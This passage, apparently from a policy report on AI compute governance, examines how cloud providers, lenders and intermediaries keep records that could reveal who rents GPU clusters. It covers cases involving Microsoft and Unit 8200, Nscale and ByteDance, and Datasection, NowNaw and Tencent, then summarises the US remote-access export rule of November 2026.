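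Bills for AI services could be much better evidence. Cloud companies usually charge for transcription by the length of the audio and for translation by the amount of text. A bill for transcribing millions of hours of audio would be hard to explain without a very large collection of recordings. Microsoft says it sold the ministry AI services "including language translation", but it hasn't said which services appear in its evidence or how much the ministry used them.

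Email may have mattered more than any of these figures. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had explained to executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that it was running out of space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. If an executive repeated this in a message, Microsoft's own records would have contained a plain description of the data. The September review never touched the customer's content, but it used more than metadata because the reviewers could read what Microsoft's staff had written about the customer, much as CoreWeave could find the insurer's name in a support message.

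It is fair to say that Microsoft didn't need the Guardian to become suspicious. Its own data linked subscriptions to a signals intelligence unit, and its staff knew that the unit wanted a great deal of storage. Someone at headquarters who put those facts together could have asked what the files were. But the suspicion would have come mostly from knowing who the customer was, since the same storage bill for a film studio would not have worried anyone.

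Smith thanked the Guardian and wrote that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

### Acting on partial evidence

Microsoft disabled the services without publicly establishing what the files contained. AP reported that Smith had described evidence of use that violated the terms of service, but his memo is more cautious, referring to evidence for elements of the reporting and to steps "to ensure compliance". Microsoft says the ministry's representatives had an opportunity to show that they had used the disabled services properly, but it hasn't published their answer.

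A provider can do this because it is enforcing a contract. It can ask the customer for an explanation and stop the service if the answer is unsatisfactory, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove what was in the files. However, an innocent customer might have to reveal confidential work to keep its account.

The data may have been moved before the review began. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, citing the Guardian, reports that up to 8,000 terabytes were hastily moved out of a Dutch data center after the August story. The 8,000 terabytes may be Unit 8200's share of the 11,500 terabytes. GeekWire dates the transfer to early August and, citing the Guardian's sources, reports that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian.

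Over a connection carrying 100 gigabits per second, the transfer would take about a week:

8,000 × 10^12 bytes ÷ (12.5 × 10^9 bytes per second) = 640,000 seconds ≈ 7.4 days

The July storage bill remains after the files are moved, which is one advantage of business records over content. Microsoft's network equipment should also have recorded a transfer of that size, and perhaps its destination. But Microsoft's final report cites only "public reporting at the time" for the planned move to a competitor.

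The ministry also kept most of its access. It controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from moving the same work to one of them. Microsoft also would not confirm that Unit 8200 was the unit it had cut off. An Israeli security official told AP that the decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) gives the view of rights groups, which welcomed the step but wanted Microsoft to review more of its work with the military.

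### The final report and the Israeli subsidiary

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026 after four years. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that several governance managers had also left and that Microsoft France would run the subsidiary temporarily. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), Globes linked the changes to an inquiry into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also attributes Haimovich's departure to a review by a team from abroad.

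Microsoft published its final report in June 2026, after Covington had finished its work. Covington's factual findings hadn't changed since September. The Decoder points out that the report doesn't mention the departures in Israel.

The five follow-up measures mostly concern people and contracts. Microsoft will strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts, and employees can now report misuse of its technology anonymously through an internal portal. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. A clearance can oblige an employee to keep a customer's secrets from colleagues, so a local manager might know what a project is for and be unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft doesn't say this happened in Israel, but including the measure suggests it saw a risk.

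None of the measures mentions monitoring customers' storage or AI usage for signs of misuse, so Microsoft seems to expect the next warning to come from a person. The closest measure is a plan to reconsider what should trigger extra checks, such as a change in the scope of a customer's work.

Tech Times reports that Ireland's data regulator has received a formal complaint about the recordings. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022 that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over data or restrict their services to Israel.

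### If the customer had been training a model

Microsoft always knew who its customer was, and the dispute was about what the customer was doing. With the contractor and the insurer, by contrast, CoreWeave could recognize the training run but would not normally know who the sponsor was.

Usage records are also better suited to laws on AI training than to rules against mass surveillance. A surveillance rule depends on what the files contain, which a storage meter doesn't measure. The European Union's threshold for AI training counts operations, which a provider can estimate from its own records. CoreWeave could therefore check a claim that a customer had passed 10^25 operations with much more confidence than Microsoft could check a claim about phone calls.

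A neocloud would have more trouble checking a late allegation. Unit 8200 began using the separate area in 2022, and Microsoft could still measure the storage when the Guardian reported on it three years later. If a former employee reported the contractor's 30-day run a year afterward, CoreWeave would have long since deleted the GPU readings and probably couldn't confirm that the servers had been training a model.

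Microsoft could also afford to lose the business. In internal documents from 2023, it estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a small amount for a company of its size. A neocloud that depends on one customer for a third of its future revenue would find it much harder to cut off that customer on partial evidence. It may also have fewer employees who know about a project and are willing to talk to a reporter.

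Suppose someone did tell a reporter that the contractor's model was for a particular insurer. CoreWeave could check the dates and the 250 servers, and a mismatch would count heavily against the story. But a match would barely support the claim about the insurer, because a source who knew about the run but named the wrong company would also get those details right. To check the name, CoreWeave would need a record that mentions the sponsor.

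## Nscale and ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary

A company that never handles the servers can hold the record that identifies a tenant's sponsor. For Nscale, a neocloud based in London, that record was a bank loan agreement. In 2025, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway. Spring accounted for $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*.

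The Financial Times revealed the connection on September 23, 2026, and reported that the arrangement was legal. At the time, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use restricted chips remotely in other countries. Whether Nscale now needs a license to keep serving Spring depends on the rule the US issued in November 2026.

At eight GPUs to a server, the cluster fills 288 servers and draws roughly 4 megawatts. That is far less than Megaspeed's space in Malaysia, but it is enough for a serious training run. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35 percent of peak speed for 90 days, the cluster performs:

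2,304 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

One run on the whole cluster would therefore pass the European Union's threshold after about nine weeks. Tom's Hardware does not report what Spring used the chips for.

### The name in the exhibit

Nscale filed the prospectus for its New York share listing on September 18, 2026. It warned investors that a few customers provided much of its revenue but did not name the largest. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, traced the name to an exhibit attached to an earlier draft of the registration statement, the documents a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares. The exhibit is a $105 million loan agreement, signed on June 12, 2025, and restated on September 22. Macquarie Bank administers the loan for the lenders as their agent. The agreement refers to a cloud services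 contract between Spring and an Nscale company.

US rules require a company to file its important contracts, though it may black out details that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential. Nscale did not black out Spring's name. Anyone who read only the September prospectus would have missed the name, so an investigator should read the exhibits to every version of a filing, including drafts.

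Dina notes that neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance, and that the link comes from the Financial Times. Singapore's company register normally lists a private company's shareholders, so tracing Spring to ByteDance was probably quick. It would have taken longer if Spring's shareholder were another holding company with an unfamiliar name.

Some investors had known about ByteDance for more than a year. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) describes an April 2025 offering document in which Nscale sought about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance. Nscale planned to rent out chips on which customers such as ByteDance would train and run models. DatacenterDynamics breaks the sum down into $1.8 billion of private credit, in a deal led by Goldman Sachs, and $900 million of preferred equity and convertible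 shares.

GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*, an investor news item, puts the expected ByteDance contract at $2 billion. ByteDance confirmed the talks but suggested this figure was too high, and the Glomfjord deal does look much smaller. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, 2,304 GPUs would earn about $60 million a year, so even a five-year contract would bring in only about $300 million.

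Nscale had reason to name ByteDance to lenders in 2025 and to leave it out of its prospectus in 2026. Lenders want to know who will pay, and ByteDance was large and profitable. By September 2026, a Chinese customer using restricted chips was a political risk, and Nscale had more attractive customers to name. Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for 85 percent of the $103 billion of contracts in the prospectus, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by ITHome, a Chinese technology site. US accounting rules allowed Nscale to name the customers expected to pay the most in future without naming the one that had paid the most in 2025.

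Revenue figures alone can mislead a reader who tries to fill in the missing name. Fortune calculated from the prospectus that Nscale's largest customer provided 52 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, as Dina reports. Revenue for those six months was $140.6 million, so this customer paid about $73 million. It would be easy to assume that it was Spring again. But at $3 per GPU-hour, the Glomfjord cluster would have earned:

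2,304 × $3 × 4,344 hours ≈ $30 million

That is about 21 percent of revenue. The largest customer was therefore either another company or Spring, which would have had to rent much more hardware than the Macquarie loan paid for.

An investigator can't rely on finding such an exhibit. Nscale published the agreement more than a year after signing it, and only because it wanted to sell shares in New York. Most neoclouds are private and file no such exhibits. But British companies must register most charges over their assets at Companies House, the national company register, usually with a copy of the document that creates the charge. These copies can show who lent money against which equipment, and sometimes against which contracts.

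### The monitoring clause

Because of Spring's link to ByteDance, Macquarie required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips. Nscale had to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might violate US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware. An outside firm also did due diligence on Spring and ByteDance to check that the deal complied with the law. The loan agreement doesn't mention ByteDance by name, so any duty in it to check the parent company must be worded generally.

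The due diligence is easier to carry out because it needs no access to the servers. A firm doing this work would typically establish who owns Spring, search sanctions and export control lists for each company in the chain, and ask what the chips were for. The resulting report, held by Nscale and probably Macquarie, connects the account holder with its parent, which none of the GPU readings could show.

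The monitoring duty is much harder to apply. The most conspicuous activity Nscale could detect was a Chinese-owned company training a model on chips it couldn't buy at home, which was legal and quite possibly the purpose of the contract. Even an accurate classifier for telling training from inference wouldn't help much, because Spring could lawfully do both. To find a violation, Nscale would have to look for signs such as chips leaving Norway or Spring letting a company on a US restricted list use its account.

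The published quotation doesn't define an anomaly or a suspicious configuration. The table lists what Nscale could reasonably measure under such a clause, and ordinary events that would produce the same readings.

| Possible violation | What Nscale could measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the chips | GPU serial numbers, missing-GPU alerts, power draw | Technicians have sent a server for repair |
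| Spring passes capacity to another company | New user accounts, login addresses and destinations for large files | Spring has hired a contractor or changed its VPN |
| Spring joins the cluster to a larger one elsewhere | Heavy outside traffic that rises and falls with the training steps | Spring is copying a dataset or backing up its files |
| Spring conceals its work | Missing telemetry, altered drivers, GPUs switched to confidential mode | Spring has updated its software or follows a strict security policy |

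Nscale could check the first row well because it runs both the Glomfjord data center and the cloud service, and can compare GPU serial numbers with the site's power draw and door logs. In Malaysia, Megaspeed and its landlords each held only part of that evidence. A nightly count of 2,304 GPUs that matched the manufacturer's list would be good evidence that no chips had left.

The other rows depend on whether Nscale rents Spring bare-metal servers or manages the cluster and its job logs. Either way, a login from Beijing wouldn't be suspicious in itself, since Spring's parent company is there. Nscale would need Spring to declare people and addresses in advance, and would have to investigate any others.

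To detect anomalies, Nscale would also need a record of Spring's usual activity. That is hard to establish for a company developing AI models, because its work keeps changing. A cluster might run one large job for six weeks, sit half idle while engineers study the results, and then run hundreds of small experiments. The simplest solution is to ask Spring for a schedule and compare its work against it, which is close to what Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024.

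Nscale would also have to keep its readings. If it deleted them after three months, as CoreWeave does, it couldn't answer a question Macquarie asked in December about a job in June. A lender that took the clause seriously would ask Nscale to keep usage records until it repaid the loan.

A report could also hurt both Nscale and Macquarie's lenders if it led Nscale to cut off Spring. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue, and the lenders, who would receive the report, relied on Spring's payments to get their money back. But concealing a violation could hurt Nscale far more if the US government found out, because Nscale depends on Nvidia for chips. The clause probably works best against blatant violations and as proof that the lender asked. It is weaker in ambiguous cases, where Nscale can honestly choose the innocent explanation.

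Neither Nscale nor Macquarie is known to have published a result, so outsiders can't tell whether Nscale ever reported an anomaly. Lenders normally keep such reports confidential. Even a public statement that Nscale had found no anomalies would mean little without its definition of an anomaly.

### Tencent in Indonesia

On December 1, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nscale had signed further contracts with Chinese companies, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter. The contracts cover at least 30 megawatts and are worth around $3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. Tencent has agreed to lease capacity at a data center in Indonesia that Nscale expects to complete in early 2027. ByteDance already uses Nscale's data centers in Iceland as well as Norway. Nscale has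 also held talks with Alibaba.

Tencent would get about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A rack of 72 such chips draws around 135 kilowatts, so Tencent's share comes to:

6,000 ÷ 72 × 135 kW ≈ 11 megawatts

This fits a report by Boursorama, a French financial site, that Tencent's chips account for about half of the data center's first 24 megawatts. Subtracting Tencent's chips from the total of 30 megawatts leaves about 19 for ByteDance and any other Chinese customers, more than four times what the Glomfjord cluster draws. But if the total includes the whole Indonesian site, only 6 megawatts remain. The published figures therefore aren't enough to determine how much ByteDance rents.

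The accounts in Hindustan Times and Boursorama include no response from Nscale. In September, Tom's Hardware reported that Nscale had said its larger contracts with Western companies would reduce Spring's share of Nscale's revenue to less than 20 percent. The December report doesn't contradict this, because $3 billion is about 3 percent of the value of the contracts in the prospectus.

In the near term, Chinese customers could matter much more than 3 percent suggests. According to ITHome, Bloomberg found that contracts worth only $2.6 billion were in effect at the end of August. The contract with Anthropic depends on Nscale meeting milestones. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in mid-November Nscale still had no committed financing for that project and the share price in its prospectus was blank. A company that needs to raise so much money has a strong reason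 to keep existing customers paying, which makes it a less impartial monitor of them.

### Why lenders read customer contracts

Chips lose value when a faster generation arrives, so a neocloud's lenders usually rely more on its customers' payments than on the chips, and the value of those payment commitments depends on the customers' creditworthiness. Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often using customer contracts as security, according to Bloomberg figures in The Business Times.

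Before lending, a bank's lawyers will normally read the contract to find out who the customer is, how long it must pay, and when it can leave. They can also check the borrower's other claims. Nscale's $35 million of equity and the $105 million Macquarie loan total $140 million, or about $61,000 for each of the 2,304 GPUs. That is a plausible price for a B200 and its share of the server and network, so the loan papers are consistent with the reported number of chips.

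Some loans create more detailed records. In February 2026 Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan, led by funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx, for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. The money is for GPU systems linked to customer contracts Nscale had already signed, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*. Nscale can draw the loan in stages as it installs the hardware.

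Lenders usually want proof before each stage of a loan like this. Invoices, delivery papers and lists of serial numbers would give them a dated record of which chips went to which site, and perhaps for which customer. ByteDance uses Nscale sites in two of the four countries, so the lenders may read its contracts. Nscale didn't identify the customers in its announcement.

A lender can know more than the landlord might about who uses a data center. GMI Cloud, a US company, sought a loan for its Thai data center, where its servers sit in a building run by the host ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. The proposed terms included a clause on early repayment if the US restricted Tencent, which makes sense only if the lenders know that Tencent is the user. The host would have no such reason to ask. It declined to comment when Bloomberg reported the plan in September, in an article The Business Times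 carried as *Nvidia partner GMI Cloud seeks US$300 million loan to buy chips*.

The proposed loan would pay a yield in the low teens, which presumably reflects the risk. GMI Cloud had recently raised $436 million for a project in Taiwan, and banks had offered more than double what it wanted. At least one fund has turned down the Thai loan, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*. NDTV doesn't give the fund's reason, but the article is about lenders' fears over Chinese customers.

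PaleBlueDot AI, another US neocloud, borrowed $255 million to buy chips for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, at a data center in Japan. After the US announced its November rule, one lender sought legal advice on whether such a change in the law could require early repayment. The answer depends on the wording of the loan and on who uses the chips. Bloomberg also reported that lenders had recently begun asking for large termination fees and higher upfront payments on chips meant for Chinese customers.

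A lender's questions can affect a deal before anyone has broken a rule. Bankers at five lenders discussed withdrawing from or not joining a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore neocloud that planned to buy GPUs for ByteDance's use in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* reports that some bankers privately called the loan dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and its financing partners to comply. Bridge's lenders had similarly responded to the Megaspeed case by tightening the wording of their loans.

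Customers' names also tend to leak through lenders. A borrower seeking several hundred million dollars may show its plans to dozens of banks and funds, most of which will never lend to it. In these cases, the names of ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Xiaohongshu reached the press largely through people familiar with the loans. Bloomberg obtained Nscale's offering document in April 2025, before Nscale had signed the Macquarie loan. When a bank later tries to sell its share of a loan, potential buyers will also want to know who the customer is.

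Lenders learn most of what they know by the day they sign. After that, they see whether payments arrive and otherwise depend on the borrower's reports. Their documents also tend to go no further than the company that signed the customer contract. In Spring's case, the contract and the ownership check lead to ByteDance but don't show which of its products used the computing. ByteDance also sells cloud services to other companies, so some of the work might not have been its own.

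Macquarie could identify ByteDance because Spring signed the contract itself. If Spring had rented the same chips through an independent reseller, the loan agreement would probably have contained the reseller's name, and the outside firm would have checked only the reseller's owners unless Macquarie had also asked who was using the chips.

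## Datasection, NowNaw and Tencent: a tenant behind an intermediary

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent was the only customer of a data center near Osaka with Nvidia B200 chips. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Tokyo company that had recently switched from marketing services to AI infrastructure. Tencent reportedly rented thousands of chips through NowNaw Japan, a smaller Tokyo company that acted as a reseller. According to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a summary of the report, Tencent had reserved most of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips for three years.

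Datasection describes its customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. When Barron's asked whether the customer was Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. All the parties say they comply with the law, including the rules on foreign cloud services. Datasection also said Nvidia and the US Commerce Department had approved its use of the chips.

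### Three orders, one of them for someone else's machines

Datasection has announced three orders from this customer, all through NowNaw. The figures in the table come from ServerNews, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) and Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026).

| Order | Site | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Near Osaka | $406 million | 5,000 B200s, which Datasection bought for $272 million |
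| September 2025 | Undisclosed | About $33.2 million a month in early 2026 | Owned by an unnamed overseas company |
| October 2025, revised in December | Sydney | $891 million over three years, plus $74 million for setup | 10,000 B300s, which Datasection agreed to buy for $521 million |

The September order arose because the customer wanted more GPUs before Datasection's own sites were ready. Datasection turned to an overseas company, which it calls the Partner. Datasection bought the capacity through Inno Japan, which NowNaw had set up, and sold it to the customer through NowNaw. The order therefore involved at least five companies, and Datasection was one of three intermediaries between the machines and their user.

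This order produced nearly all of Datasection's AI revenue in the year to March 2026. Datasection (2026) put sales from the order at ¥30.6 billion (about $200 million) and expected none from Sydney, because the site's opening had slipped from March to July. The first Japanese site was also not due to open until mid-2026, according to a May notice from Datasection (2026).

The monthly bill gives a rough idea of how many chips the Partner supplied. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* cites a Datasection filing that puts the price of a B200 at $3.09 an hour. At that rate, a 30-day month comes to:

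$33.2 million ÷ ($3.09 × 720 hours) ≈ 14,900 GPUs

That is close to the 15,000 chips in the Financial Times report, so the chips Tencent was reportedly using may have been the Partner's. The match could be a coincidence, since 5,000 chips for Osaka and 10,000 for Sydney also add up to 15,000. The Partner may also have charged a different price or supplied a different model. If it supplied 14,900 B200s, they could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 35 percent of peak speed, almost the reporting threshold in the former US executive order.

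Datasection's fee for leaving this project also suggests that it was acting as a reseller. In August 2026 NowNaw agreed to pay it $35 million, which the two companies based on estimated gross profit for the remaining 18 months. At the early 2026 rate, revenue over those months would have been about $600 million, so the fee implies a gross margin of roughly 6 percent. A company that had bought the GPUs itself would need a much larger margin to recover the cost.

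### Which records name whom

DigiCo Infrastructure REIT, a property trust, owned the Sydney building, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). DigiCo's lease file would list Datasection and perhaps Datasection's Australian subsidiary. NowNaw might be in the door log, because Datasection planned to outsource some of the site's operation and maintenance to it. Tencent would have had no reason to appear in DigiCo's records unless it sent staff or ordered its own cable into the building.

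Even the location of Datasection's chips is hard to follow. Datasection's *The First Shipment of GPU Servers Equipped with NVIDIA B200s Has Arrived* (2025) describes 625 servers with 5,000 B200s, bought from the Taiwanese supplier GIGA Computing. Datasection had said it would build this cluster in Osaka. By May 2026, the company was linking the July 2025 order to a site with 5,080 B300s, which w.media places in Inzai, near Tokyo. The w.media article also lists a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok. These may be the Osaka chips, but the article doesn't say so. Comparing GIGA Computing's list of serial numbers with the machines in Bangkok would show whether they are.

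Datasection almost certainly knows who the customer is. It withholds the name at the customer's request, and it states that the two companies have no shareholdings or staff in common, which it could hardly check without knowing the customer's identity. It could therefore match serial numbers with a customer for the machines it bought. For the Partner's machines, it may know the customer but not the serial numbers, and the Partner's contract file may identify no customer beyond Inno Japan or Datasection.

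NowNaw has the most complete set of records. It deals with the customer, helps develop the software that manages Datasection's clusters, and does some of the maintenance. Records of its ownership would be much less helpful than Spring's, because Datasection's notices listed a private individual with 90 percent as NowNaw's main shareholder, and by August 2026 they listed a different individual with the same share.

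NowNaw's finances might help identify its customer. NowNaw has share capital of ¥10 million, or about $64,000, while the Sydney contract alone was worth $891 million. A careful supplier would want a deposit, a guarantee or proof that the customer had committed to pay. Any of these might identify the customer, but Datasection has published no such document and says confidentiality prevents it from disclosing NowNaw's accounts.

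Tencent would know the engineers' names, the projects and the budgets that funded them. Like ByteDance, it sells cloud services, so if it passed some of the capacity to its own customers, it would be the first company in the chain with internal records identifying the end user.

Nvidia can probably use its sales records to trace the chips to the server maker, and through it to Datasection. Nvidia had good reason to ask who the end customer was, because Datasection announced in July 2025 that it was building the Osaka cluster at the request of one of the world's largest cloud providers (*アジア最大級の日本初となる NVIDIA B200 搭載 AIスーパークラスターの構築を発表*, 2025). Nvidia has defended such arrangements in general, saying that the export rules allow them by design, but has not published what it knew about this customer.

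### Contracts and logins

In its notices, Datasection calls NowNaw an agent but also says that NowNaw bears contractual risks toward the customer, which is more typical of a reseller, so NowNaw's legal role is unclear. An agent who signs on behalf of a named company puts that company's name in the contract, but a reseller can sign in its own name alone. If NowNaw signed for itself, Datasection could invoice it every month and receive the money from a Tokyo bank account without ever entering Tencent's name in its accounts.

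Running the cluster takes more information than billing for it does. Someone has to create user accounts, decide which network addresses may connect, and know whom to call when a server fails. In Sydney, the $74 million setup fee covered a cluster dedicated to the customer and its network and security design. Engineers can't easily design a private connection without knowing where the other end is, so the design papers would probably contain the customer's addresses and the names of its technical staff.

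Suppose a GPU fails at 2 a.m. and an engineer at Tencent writes to NowNaw, which asks Datasection to replace the fifth GPU in server 212. Datasection's repair ticket names only NowNaw, while NowNaw's ticket includes the engineer's email address. An investigator with both tickets could match them by server number and time.

An investigator might be able to identify Tencent from the server's login records without either ticket. In an exclusive cluster, everyone who logs in should work for the customer, a contractor, or the companies that maintain the machines. If most logins came from accounts with Tencent email addresses, that would be strong evidence that Tencent was using the cluster.

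A login from a Tencent network address is weaker evidence, because it could come from any of Tencent's cloud customers. ServerNews reports that NowNaw's role as intermediary is meant to protect data. NowNaw could do that partly by routing every connection through its own gateway, in which case Datasection would see only NowNaw's address.

### After the order ended

When Datasection left the Partner project in August 2026, it and NowNaw ended their contract retroactively from April 1. The customer may have kept using the machines. The fee is based partly on the risks NowNaw bears toward the customer, which suggests that NowNaw kept the customer and now supplies it without Datasection. If so, Datasection, a listed company, lost almost ¥80 billion of expected revenue from its forecast even though the same servers kept running for the same user.

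The backdating could also mislead an investigator who later asked which contracts covered the service in May 2026. They might be told that Datasection had no part in it. Logs and messages from that month, if anyone kept them, would show whether Datasection's staff were still working on the cluster.

On November 16, 2026, the day the US announced its rule on remote access to chips, Datasection cut its sales forecast for the year to March 2027 from ¥162.2 billion to ¥17.3 billion. Its share price halved within days. The Taiwanese newspaper report *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及* (聯合新聞網) describes Datasection as the first major company hurt by the rule.

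The dates don't support this explanation for the forecast. According to EconoTimes' *Datasection Cuts Sales Forecast 89% After ¥80 Billion AI Order Is Terminated* (2026), Datasection blamed the terminated order, project delays, slow progress on prospective projects and long negotiations over server specifications. The order had ended three months before the rule. The owner of the Sydney site gave notice on August 31 that it intended to end its agreement with Datasection, and Datasection accepted the termination in November. Investors may still have sold their shares because of the rule, since it threatened the customer that Datasection's remaining plans depended on.

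The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power. An S&P analyst quoted in Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* equates that threshold with about 1 megawatt. Datasection had planned 20 megawatts for Sydney. It had reserved the right to cancel the contracts if US rules changed, and expected that at worst it would have to stop operations for "say, a week" while it found new customers. That estimate looks optimistic, given how much of its AI revenue came from one customer.

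Using an intermediary no longer keeps such a deal outside the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can cover services supplied through an intermediary, and warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

### Aivres, Indosat and INF Tech

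In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on another chain, in which the server maker Aivres sold Nvidia equipment to Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, and the Chinese firm INF Tech used the chips. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*, which summarizes the Journal's report, describes a route through partners, subsidiaries and foreign telecoms that did not appear to break US law.

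In this chain the intermediary, Indosat, bought the servers, so it should have both the purchase papers and the agreement for their use. An investigator could learn from Indosat alone which machines it owned and who was using them. In Datasection's September order, the Partner owned the machines while NowNaw dealt with the customer, so the investigator would need records from both.

Indosat's purchase could leave the companies that supplied the chips knowing less. Aivres and Nvidia could accurately record a sale to an Indonesian telecom company, which has many ordinary uses for servers. INF Tech would appear in the sales record only if someone had asked what the servers were for or helped arrange the rental.

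### Marketplaces and resellers

Customer and machine records are also separate on GPU marketplaces, websites where many owners offer machines for rent, often by the hour. The marketplace typically has the renter's email address and payment details, but it has no access to the machine. The owner sees a program start on its server and later receives a payment from the marketplace. If the owner controls the operating system, it may be able to read the renter's files without knowing who the renter is.

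An investigator would have to match the two sets of records by machine and time. If the marketplace deleted the rental record, the investigator might never be able to identify the renter from the owner's logs. Large training runs are unlikely to use scattered machines of this kind.

A reseller can create the same gap on a single fast cluster, because the reseller keeps the list that links its customers to the user numbers in the neocloud's job log. If the reseller went bankrupt, that list might be lost, even though the neocloud would still have the complete log.

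### Why a customer might want an intermediary

A foreign company may want a local firm to handle contracts, invoices and repairs in the local language and time zone. An intermediary can also combine capacity from several suppliers and take on the risk that one of them delivers late. NowNaw seems to have done real work of this kind. Datasection's *Annual Securities Report* (2026) lists 26 staff at the parent company in March 2026, so Datasection had good reason to hire others to help run its clusters. A large cloud company may also use an intermediary to keep competitors from learning how much capacity it is renting.

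Other reasons are more suspect. An intermediary can keep a politically awkward name out of a listed company's accounts, or satisfy a know-your-customer check that stops at the direct customer. A small company can also take the blame for a violation and then close, with little harm to the sponsor. ServerNews reports that Datasection took steps to stay outside certain Japanese laws, including those on currency control. It doesn't describe the steps, but signing with a Tokyo company instead of a foreign one could have been one of them.

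Tencent seems more likely to have used an intermediary for discretion than to evade US law. The US did not ban such rentals in 2025, and Datasection apparently knew who its customer was. Tencent doesn't always use an intermediary. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, describes a later five-year lease of about 100,000 chips from Oracle, worth about $7 billion, and mentions no intermediary. Neither Tencent nor Oracle commented on the report.

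A supplier could test an intermediary by asking what work it does for its fee, whether it has other customers, and whether it will name the end user in writing. NowNaw could easily answer the first question. Outsiders can't tell whether it has any other customer of comparable size without seeing its accounts.

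## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a data center outside the United States could rent thousands of Nvidia chips to Tencent through a small Tokyo reseller, and the companies involved could reasonably believe they needed no US license. BIS, the US export control agency, changed that with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It released the document on November 16 as an interim final rule, a regulation that applies before the agency has considered public comments. The rule took effect on November 19. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review (2026).

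Most of the records in the earlier cases exist because a company wanted to get paid, fix a machine or protect a loan. The rule adds a legal reason to record who is behind a tenant, because that can now determine whether a chip sale is lawful.

### When a supplier needs a license

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern US exports of commercial goods with possible military uses. It covers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but that exemption doesn't apply here if the seller knows of a prohibited use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

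A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to or for a company from a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of restricted countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

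The test is where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Spring, for example, is registered in Singapore but counts as Chinese because ByteDance owns it.

The rule also covers indirect access, extending to customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a German software firm rents a large cluster in Norway to train a model for a bank in Shanghai, the deal may need a license even though nobody in China logs in.

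If a data center abroad starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a license. Data centers that were already providing such a service have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case.

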